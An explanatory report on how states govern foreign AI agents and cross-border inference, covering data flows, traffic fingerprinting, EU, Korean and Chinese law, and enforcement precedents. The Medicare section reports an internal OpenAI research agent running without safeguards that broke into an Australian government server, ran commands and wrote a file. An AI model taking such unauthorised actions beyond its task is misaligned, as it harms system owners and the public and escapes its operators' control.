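# Border Controls for AI Agents and Cross-Border Inference

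## What crosses the border when a foreign AI agent acts in a country?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as browsing, making payments or running code, with little human supervision. Agents work over the internet, so the person who gives the order, the company that runs the agent, the computers it runs on and the website where it acts can be in four different countries. Border controls for AI agents are the laws and technical measures a state uses to try to govern what foreign agents do to people and systems on its territory, or to decide which foreigners may use its own companies' models. Some of these measures, such as blocking websites and licensing exports, are decades old, while others, such as asking for proof of who is responsible for an agent, are new.

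How well any border control on AI agents can work depends on which data and money pass from one country to another while an agent does its job, and on who along the way can see them.

### The loop and the people behind it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful results. Inference means running the trained model to produce an output, such as an answer or an action. An agent repeats inference in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and the current state of, say, a web page. The model outputs a tool call, which is an instruction such as "click the date field". The software carries out the instruction and gives the model the updated state of the page. Cross-border inference is inference run on a computer in one country for a user in another, or with effects there.

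Legal duties fall on the people and companies around this loop. A provider develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One agent can have two providers, because the company that sells the agent often builds it on another company's model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the European Union's AI Act applies to agents, points out that the model's maker cannot foresee every tool and setting in which the model will be used, while the agent's seller depends on the maker for information about the model's limits. A regulator abroad may therefore have to find two companies, perhaps in two countries.

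Sometimes an agent has no provider. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a user can build an agent around it at home. In that case, only the model file crosses a border, and it does so once, possibly months before the agent does anything.

### One booking, four countries

Suppose a user in country A tells an agent to book and pay for a flight. A company in B runs the agent, its servers are in C, and the airline's website is in D.

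The route an agent's traffic takes depends on where its browser runs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents on a mock flight booking. Two of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, ran their browsers in the cloud. The other five, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, ran on the user's machine.

**The prompt** travels from A to C in encrypted form. The network operator in A can see where the packets go, how large they are and when they leave, but cannot read them. The provider can read all of it because the model needs the plain text. The traffic may never pass through country B, even though the company that controls the service is based there.

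**Inference** takes place entirely in C. Nothing crosses a border at the moment the model chooses what to do.

**The tool call** differs between the two designs. A cloud agent opens the airline's website from C, so the website receives a connection from a data centre in C, and nothing in the connection itself indicates A or B. With an agent on the user's device, the model's instruction goes from C back to A, and the user's browser contacts the website from an ordinary home IP address. The contents of the page then go from A to C so that the model can choose its next step.

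Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity put details of the second design on the public record. The suit concerns Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant shops on Amazon for its users. According to the appeals court, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), in which the US digital-rights group sided with Perplexity, adds that only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon, not Perplexity's servers.

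**Login and payment** come last. According to the brief, Comet keeps the password on the user's device, and Perplexity's servers could receive a card number only if a page on the user's screen displayed it. A cloud agent has to hold the login session in C because its browser is there. Payment follows the usual card route. The website passes the card details to its payment processor, which asks the user's bank in A for approval, and money moves from A to D. The bank sees the merchant, amount and country, but it cannot tell whether a person or an agent placed the order unless someone adds a marker to the approval request.

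### Telling an agent from ordinary traffic

The network operator in A can most easily identify AI traffic by its destination, since large providers use known addresses. A relay in a third country hides the destination. The encrypted traffic still has a pattern, though, because AI services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and the size and timing of the packets vary with the text.

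Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much that shape reveals. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and trained a classifier on packet sizes, directions and timing alone. The classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, averaged across models, compared with 10% for guessing. It sorted requests into six types, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. In separate runs by teams of agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, similarly identified which of 50 agents was in use, with an F1 score of 0.866 (the score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They could also tell what the agent was doing,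 since activities such as searching the web and drawing an image produce different patterns of bursts and pauses.

A government should not expect numbers like these on a national network. The first study used ten small models that the researchers hosted themselves, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. Rewording the prompts cut its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. If one connection in a thousand carries agent traffic, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about ten false alarms for every agent it finds.

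These studies also cover only the connection between the user or agent and the model. When a cloud agent in C opens a website in D, the network operator in D sees an ordinary browser fetching a page. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that monitoring software on the user's device doesn't help either, because the agent never runs on that device.

A website is better placed to recognise an agent. Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times on a test site and compared them with 56 students. The technical details that browsers report were a mediocre guide, partly because several agents used the same ordinary browser on the same kind of computer, but the agents' behaviour identified them almost perfectly. Manus typed with gaps of about 1.4 milliseconds between keys, several others pasted whole phrases at once, and none scrolled smoothly. Yet the bot filter of Cloudflare, which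 screens traffic for a large share of the web, caught only one of the seven. Most of these agents made no effort to pass for human, but Wang and colleagues expect that later ones may. Companies also don't always want their agents recognised. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Perplexity declined to add a label to the line of text that identifies a browser to websites. The label would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

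### Where a state can act

The booking passes through seven places where a government could apply a rule.

| Place | Country | What it can see | What a state could order there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A | The request and the result | Do not use certain agents |
| Network operator | A, and D for the website's side | Addresses, packet sizes, timing | Block a service |
| App store | A, if the store does business there | Who installs the agent | Remove the app |
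| Website | D | The visitor's address, browser and behaviour | Turn away or report agents |
| Bank | A and D | Merchant, amount, country | Refuse payments to a provider or a seller |
| Cloud host | C | Its customer and the computing used | Cut off the customer |
| Provider | B | The whole task | Refuse users, keep records, change the agent |

Network operators, app stores, banks and large websites can serve as gatekeepers, meaning businesses with a presence in the country that a foreign service must pass through. The provider knows the most about the task, but in this example it is out of reach of both countries where the task has its effects. The state is in a better position when A and D are the same country, meaning a resident uses a foreign agent on a domestic website, because five of the seven places are then on its soil. The hard case is a foreign user sending a foreign agent to a domestic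 site, where the state has the website, the merchant's bank and its own networks, where little of the activity is visible.

B and C, where the provider and the cloud host are based, can also stop people in A from using the agent, either through an export control (a rule that requires a government licence before technology goes to foreigners) or by pressing the company to turn away foreign users. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* (Warthon, 2026) lists dependence on foreign models, cloud services and data centres among the main transatlantic risks of agents, because such dependence leaves one side with less power and less ability to hold anyone to account. A country may therefore have as much reason to worry about losing access to foreign agents as about letting them in.

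A state's power to make rules, called jurisdiction to prescribe, can cover people and acts abroad. Its power to compel obedience, called jurisdiction to enforce, normally stops at its own territory. Country D may pass a law that covers the company in B, on the ground that the booking took effect in D, but its police cannot search an office in B or seize a server in C unless those countries agree. Several states may have a claim to prescribe at once. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list possible grounds for such a claim: where a system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) foresees home governments objecting when a foreign regulator reaches their companies, and providers facing contradictory duties from several regulators.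 Without help from B or C, D's enforcement is largely limited to the gatekeepers in its own territory.

### Why states want control

Privacy is one concern. An agent needs access to email, files and calendars to be useful, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* warns that it may leak them to other services. Security is another, since an agent that writes and runs code can damage systems in a country without anyone involved being there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Consumer protection also matters because agents spend real money, with uneven results. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Some people fear that foreign software will do work that residents are now paid to do. Others complain that the money paid for that work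 will go abroad too, and a 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily, an Australian news site, proposed a levy on AI subscriptions to fund retraining.

### Agents as immigrants

At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told leaders to expect millions of AI immigrants that "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas" (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, transcribed by Digital Watch, 2026). Harari said they would take jobs, change the local culture and be loyal to a corporation or government overseas, most probably in China or the United States. In *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that advanced AI fits the fears of opponents of immigration, who picture newcomers with doubtful values undercutting wages, gaining influence and finally pushing the locals aside. Grace thinks AI is worse than that picture, since its values may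 be far stranger than any foreigner's, its labour cheaper and its numbers much larger.

The image captures why a government might care who an agent works for. But it combines two things that Grace treats separately in an earlier post, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026): a large supply of cheap mental work, and the arrival of new actors with their own aims. Foreign call centres also sell cheap work without anyone moving, and states have long treated that as trade.

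The comparison with immigration is a poor guide to enforcement. Visas, quotas and deportation all assume one person in one place, but a provider can start a thousand copies of an agent in the time it takes to refuse one, and every copy can do the same job. An agent also has no body to stop at a checkpoint or put on a plane. The closest equivalent is a server in C, which C may not want to hand over. Agents don't yet have an equivalent of a passport either, because an identity that one country issues to an agent is not valid in another, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes of China's scheme.

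An agent may act in a place without entering it, at least by one court's reasoning. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order that had barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's customer accounts. The law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the judges read "access", in the main US anti-hacking statute, as entering the computer system itself, which the user had done and Perplexity had not. The assistant, in words that EFF quotes from the ruling, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity and Amazon are both American companies, but the court's reasoning doesn't depend on where Perplexity's servers are. If they had been abroad, only screenshots going out and advice coming back would have crossed the border.

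The ruling covers one statute at a preliminary stage, and the court left room for Amazon to bring other claims. It would also fit a cloud agent poorly, because the provider's own machine opens the website. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported.

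## When does a country's law cover a foreign AI service?

Laws that reach abroad differ in the link they require between a company and the state's territory, such as a sale, an effect or the person whose data the company handles. A foreign provider without the link a law requires has no obligations under that law, even if the state could easily block its website.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2(1) of the AI Act sets out who must follow it. Point (a) covers any provider, wherever it is based, that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks, while an AI system is a working product built around a model. Point (b) covers deployers located in the EU. Both points follow product safety law, under which a foreign toy maker must meet EU rules for the toys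 it sells in the EU.

The Act doesn't mention agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent still meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments".

Point (c) goes further than the other two. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if they sell nothing there. According to Recital 22, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, legislators wanted to prevent EU businesses from escaping much of the Act by sending data abroad, having a contractor run the AI there and receiving only the result.

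The AI Act's phrase "used in the Union" is vague, since an agent's output can end up almost anywhere. In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Bartylla proposes that when a contractor works for an EU client, the output is used in the EU if handing over the system itself would have counted as placing it on the EU market.

The output is harder to place when a foreign company runs the system for its own purposes, as when a dating app based abroad sorts its EU users with a prohibited biometric technique. If the AI controls conditions at a physical place, such as the temperature in a server farm, Bartylla locates the output there, even if EU customers depend on the servers. If another EU law already regulates the activity, as banking and privacy law often do, that law's territorial reach should decide. The location of the affected person settles the matter only in the remaining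 cases.

Bartylla rejects, for most cases, the simpler reading that an output is used wherever it creates a risk for someone, citing the Act's drafting history. Point (g) of the same article mentions affected people in the EU, and the European Parliament's draft limited that point to systems already on the EU market. Bartylla infers that legislators did not want a person's presence in the EU to trigger the Act by itself. But the final text dropped the limit, and a court could take that change as a sign that legislators wanted presence alone to be enough.

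The Act's reach is narrower for AI models than for AI systems. Point (c) names only AI systems, so on Bartylla's reading a general-purpose model falls under the Act only if someone places it on the EU market. Suppose a US recruiter builds an agent on a model whose maker doesn't offer it in the EU, and sends the agent's results to a German client. The agent falls under the Act, but the model's maker doesn't have to give companies building on its model the technical information the Act would otherwise require.

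### Privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers companies with an office or other establishment in the EU under Article 3(1). Article 3(2) extends it to companies without one if they handle the data of people in the EU to offer them goods or services, free or paid, or to monitor their behaviour there. A website does not count as an offer just because people in the EU can open it. Under recital 23, the company must evidently intend to serve people in a member state, and pricing in a local currency can be one sign of this. European authorities relied on the monitoring rule when they fined Clearview AI, a US face-search company. The Chinese chatbot maker DeepSeek claimed in 2025 that EU law did not apply to it.

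The offering rule works well for a chatbot with subscribers in France, but badly for an agent that handles the data of someone who never chose the service. If an American company's agent emails a shop owner in Lyon and stores the reply, the company has not offered the owner a service, and one exchange of emails hardly counts as monitoring.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is worded more broadly. Article 4 covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, even if the company did not aim its service at Koreans. But the largest fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any.

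China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 has the internet regulator notify other agencies, which take "technical measures" against the service. The article doesn't provide for a fine. Enforcement relies on networks inside China, so it needs no cooperation from the provider or its home government. The Interim Measures don't cover a foreign agent that a Chinese company uses only internally, because the company doesn't offer it to the public.

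Like the GDPR, China's privacy law covers companies abroad that provide products or services to people in the country or analyse their behaviour. The Chinese regulator can put offenders on a list of organisations that may not receive personal data from China.

### A US hiring agent and a German firm

Suppose a US company sells an agent that reads CVs and scores applicants, and a German firm subscribes to it to fill a job in Munich. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers the US company because it has supplied a system on the EU market, and Article 2(1)(b) covers the German firm as deployer. Both are covered even if inference runs in Virginia.

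Now suppose the firm hires a US recruiter, who runs the agent in the US and emails back five names. Point (c) covers both the recruiter and the company that made the agent because the German firm uses the scores in the EU, even though nobody has sold an AI system there. The agent's maker may never have sought European business. Bartylla argues that the EU principle of proportionality should protect a provider that has done everything reasonable, such as displaying warnings, to keep its outputs out of the EU, but the Act contains no such exception.

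The GDPR applies directly to the German firm but less directly to the US company. The offering rule fits the US company poorly because it serves the firm, not the applicants. The company's duties come mainly from the contract that the GDPR requires the German firm to sign with anyone who processes data on its behalf.

Article 22 of the GDPR may matter more, because it restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency Schufa, which held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if it determines the outcome. By the same reasoning, if the firm interviews only the applicants the agent ranks highest, the agent's score may be a restricted decision, even though a US company produced it.

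The AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, which normally brings duties on risk management, human oversight and testing before sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Until the hiring duties start, the US company's main duties under the Act are narrower. The agent must tell any applicants it chats with that they are dealing with AI, and it may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices.

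### The duty to appoint a local representative

Several of these laws require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, so that a regulator that cannot enforce its rules abroad has someone within its own borders to deal with.

| Law | Who must appoint a representative | Largest fine for failing to |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Companies that fall under Article 3(2), except for occasional, low-risk processing | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
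| AI Act, Article 22 | Non-EU providers of high-risk systems, once the postponed duties start | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Non-EU providers of general-purpose models, except open models without "systemic risk" | €15 million or 3% |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 36 | Companies without a Korean office that pass a size threshold, such as a million daily users in Korea | 30 million won |
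| China, privacy law, Article 53 | Companies abroad that the law covers | 50 million yuan or 5%, in serious cases |

The representative gives the regulator somewhere to send its demands and keeps documents the regulator can obtain. Under the AI Act, a representative must keep the provider's technical documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must resign and inform the authorities. Authorities can fine the representative of a provider of high-risk AI for failing to do its own tasks, whereas a GDPR representative is not liable in place of the company it represents.

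The duty to appoint an EU representative is weakest against the companies that most need watching, because a company that ignores the rest of the law can ignore this duty too. In 2021, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Locatefamily.com, a site outside the EU that published people's addresses, €525,000 for having no representative, but had nobody to collect the fine from. The duty adds less for large AI providers because companies such as OpenAI and Google already have Irish subsidiaries.

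### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties, but the office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information or access. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

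The office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meaning discussions with the provider's engineers and lawyers. In its account, Wilson Sonsini mentions no formal demand or fine against any provider, European or foreign, and says it is difficult to predict how the office will use its powers. The office may already have used them on a non-EU company, since it can request documents without announcing it. Earlier, in May 2026, Chambers reported that authorities were still dealing with AI mostly through privacy, consumer and competition law.

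### The Medicare breach

Australia had no general AI law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government systems. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had reaffirmed in April that existing laws were the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

The breach happened early on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site for health statistics, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of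 the internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. That was 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and about 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia.

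Australia's criminal law did extend to California. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore on earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, identifies two relevant offences in the federal Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised modification of data. Both cover conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, and the agent wrote a file on an Australian government server. Intent is the difficulty, because prosecutors must prove that a person meant to cause the unauthorised access, and OpenAI had asked only for research on medical spending. Sparke Helmore adds that evidence would be hard to collect across borders. The Privacy Act protects personal information, so it had little to apply to if OpenAI's review is right.

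Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first promised that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). On 10 November, a reporter asked him whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

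The government announced that day that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has not released the review's full text. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The laws are due in 2027.

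Another recommendation addresses the problem of intent with a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit a crime if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would then argue about precautions, which are easier to judge than what anyone at OpenAI intended, although the records of those precautions would still be in the United States.

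A reporting deadline starting when the company discovered the incident would have saved only about one of the three months. The longest delay occurred because OpenAI did not check what its agents had done, and only a duty to monitor them would have shortened it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised another problem by asking where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

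The EU AI Act might not have covered the same breach in Germany. Point (a) would not apply, because an internal research agent is not on any market. Point (c) might, if the commands that the agent ran on a German server count as output used in the EU. But Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product's release, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether a stray training run counts as real-world testing. The drafters had in mind companies that offer a service to Europeans, and OpenAI had not offered this agent to anyone. South Korea's wording would suit such a case better because it is based on effects.

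### Decisions against foreign providers

Few countries have a settled practice of acting against AI companies abroad. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared 24 countries using public records up to 31 August 2026. One of their 22 indicators combines mutual recognition of certificates, dispute handling and cross-border enforcement. On that indicator, at most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had what they call relatively stable arrangements.

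To reach that level, a country needed at least one court ruling or official decision on a foreign AI provider since 2024, plus some joint investigation or exchange of information with another country. It also needed a channel for cross-border complaints or a compliance check on services from abroad. Other countries may have issued decisions without meeting the other conditions, but Qiao and colleagues do not publish a separate count of decisions. They also did not measure whether companies obeyed, and they count a single ban the same as a series of fines that a company paid.

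A foreign provider that expects such a decision can comply, rearrange its business to escape the rule, or leave the market. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, treats these responses as part of a contest in which governments also use regulation to favour their own industries. The central trade-off is between arbitrage, where companies shift activity to places with laxer rules, and fragmentation, where every country has its own rules and companies must adapt to each or stay away. Some governments may harmonise their rules in groups of like-minded countries, but Lancieri expects conflicting interests to push others towards isolation. Lancieri bases these predictions on the history of cloud computing and of competition, privacy and intellectual property law, and does not measure how AI companies behave.

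Point (c) of the AI Act illustrates the trade-off. It stops companies from avoiding the Act by running the hiring agent in Virginia. But it also gives small foreign providers a reason to geoblock, or refuse to serve users who appear to be in certain countries. A US recruiter with two German clients, for example, may find it cheaper to drop them than to document how its agent scores applicants. Bartylla's proposed exception for providers that try to keep their outputs out of the EU would strengthen this incentive.

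## How well have rules on earlier remote services been enforced?

States have tried for more than twenty years to make companies abroad obey rules on what they sell over the internet. Foreign sellers now declare billions of euros in tax to EU governments every year, while one US company has ignored about €100 million in fines from European privacy regulators. Both sets of laws apply to companies abroad, so territorial scope cannot explain the difference.

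### VAT on digital services

Value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that the seller collects from the customer. The EU has charged it on digital services from outside the bloc since 2003. A company outside the EU that sells a subscription to a consumer in France owes French VAT from the first sale. The seller must work out where each customer lives, normally from two pieces of evidence that agree, such as a billing address and an IP address. Through the one-stop shop, it can register in one member state, file one quarterly return and make one payment. That state passes the money on to the customers' countries.

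EU rules presume that a platform selling someone else's app is the seller for VAT purposes, so Apple or Google accounts for the tax on a small foreign developer's sales. A business customer reports the VAT on its own return, and the foreign seller collects none.

Companies declared €38.8 billion in VAT through the one-stop shop in 2025, up from €33.1 billion in 2024 and €19.5 billion in 2022, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce and the boom*. Businesses established in the EU declared €27.9 billion of the 2025 total, much of it on goods, and importers of small parcels declared €7.7 billion. Companies with no establishment in the EU declared the remaining €3.2 billion on services to consumers, up from €2.8 billion. At a VAT rate of 21%, that implies about €15 billion of sales. The €3.2 billion understates what foreign technology companies pay, because many large US firms bill Europeans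 through a subsidiary in Ireland or Luxembourg.

The European Commission (2025) compiles these figures from member states' statistics. They show the amounts declared, not how much tax was due. They leave out foreign companies that never register, and tax offices have few ways of finding small ones. Growth may also reflect higher sales more than better compliance. Even so, no other regime here has raised as much money, year after year, from sellers with no local presence.

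### Online gambling

Many European countries license some gambling sites and ban the rest. Regulators judge the result by "channelisation", the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites.

The Netherlands opened its online gambling market in October 2021, regulated by the Kansspelautoriteit (KSA). About 94% of Dutch players gamble with licensed operators, SBC News (2026) reports. But SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026) puts those operators' share of gross gaming revenue, meaning what players lose, at 56% at the start of 2025 and 53% in the second half of the year. If nobody used both kinds of site, the average player on an illegal site would be losing about 14 times as much as the average player on a licensed one. Some people do use both, so the true ratio is uncertain, but heavy gamblers clearly matter most to the illegal market.

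Even the share of revenue is disputed. The other SBC News article gave about 49% for early 2025, seven points lower for roughly the same months. Illegal sites don't publish accounts, so their revenue has to be estimated. Members of the Dutch parliament have asked the government which method the regulator uses, in questions published in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. In June 2026, Seijsener (2026), in *Speech Ella Seijsener, namens de RvB, 4 juni 2026*, told the industry on the regulator's behalf that channelisation was about the same as six months earlier. A fall of three points may be just noise.

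Dutch policy also made licensed sites less attractive. The state raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 37.8% in two steps, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Licensed sites must enforce monthly deposit limits of €700, or €300 for players under 25. Average losses on licensed sites fell by more than a quarter in a year, to about €120 a month, so the limits seem to protect the people who stay, but the people with the largest losses have the strongest reason to leave.

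SoloAzar reports that the regulator acts against illegal sites by pressing the businesses that serve them, including payment firms, internet providers, hosts and software developers. Pursuing the operators directly can fail even inside the EU. In 2023, Malta, where many gambling companies are based, passed a law requiring its courts to refuse to enforce foreign judgments against Maltese licensees over services that are legal in Malta. The law was aimed mainly at refund claims by Austrian and German players.

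Sweden's regulator estimated channelisation at 85% for 2024, higher than in the Netherlands, using web traffic and a survey of players, though the betting company ATG has published lower estimates. Sweden taxes gambling revenue at 22%, which may explain part of the difference. Swedish law also has a gap that doesn't affect the Dutch figures. It covers only sites that direct their service at Sweden, for instance by taking kronor, so an English-language site that takes euros can accept Swedish players without a licence. In 2025 a government inquiry proposed covering any site on which people in Sweden can play.

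The United States tried to enforce its ban on online gambling, which Antigua and Barbuda challenged at the World Trade Organization, by cutting off payments. A 2006 law made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and later rules required banks and card networks to have procedures for identifying and blocking those payments. London-listed PartyGaming stopped taking American bets within two weeks of the law's passage, although most of its revenue came from them, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day.

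Its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed. In 2011, US prosecutors charged their founders and alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to fake online shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls. Mislabelling a payment was enough to get around the code that card networks use to mark gambling. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million. Smaller offshore sites still take American bets. The evidence for the US approach is that some companies left and others were prosecuted. There is no reliable count of play before and after, but the evidence suggests that payment controls work best on companies that already have something to lose.

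### Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million under the GDPR. In May of that year, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. As of late 2025, no regulator had reported receiving any of this money.

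Even the question of jurisdiction can take years to settle. In the British case against Clearview, the ICO took three and a half years to get a ruling that UK data protection law applied, and that ruling was itself open to appeal. A tribunal cancelled the ICO's fine in 2023 on the ground that Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal, as the law firm RPC explains in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). In December 2025, the Upper Tribunal allowed Clearview to go to the Court of Appeal.

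URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* calls fines on companies with no UK assets practically unenforceable, so the ICO would not collect its fine from Clearview even if it won. Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it had no office or customers in the EU, so it also has little to lose there, and it can collect Europeans' photographs from anywhere. The privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who would face personal risk if they travelled to Europe.

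Clearview could not avoid enforcement in the United States by staying away. People whose faces it had collected sued it, mainly under an Illinois biometric data law, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value.

### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services with users in the UK, wherever the company is based. Among other things, it requires sites that show pornography to check that visitors are adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

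By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom first targeted small, risky sites, most of them abroad, and some were incorporated in places where company registers reveal little about owners. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

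An unpaid fine is a poor guide to whether a site changed. Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that four of the nine non-paying providers had geoblocked the UK and three were carrying on as before, according to an account quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). Geoblocking keeps out British children who don't hide their location. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 73% of the 88 adult services whose providers Ofcom had investigated had either introduced age checks or blocked UK users. The threat of enforcement evidently changed many sites that UK bailiffs could not reach. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that another pornography provider had brought in age checks as it received a £730,000 fine.

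The American message board 4chan refused to comply with the UK Online Safety Act. In October 2025, Ofcom fined it £20,000 for withholding information, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because foreign government bodies are normally immune from such suits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). It remained unclear whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but the judge observed that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all.

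That is the passage that helps 4chan's lawyer, who quotes it in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. If that is right, open defiance is rare, though platforms that don't refuse may still not comply. Two bills in Congress would go further than the court and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

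Companies that do business in Britain take their objections to British courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content, and lost in the High Court in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026).

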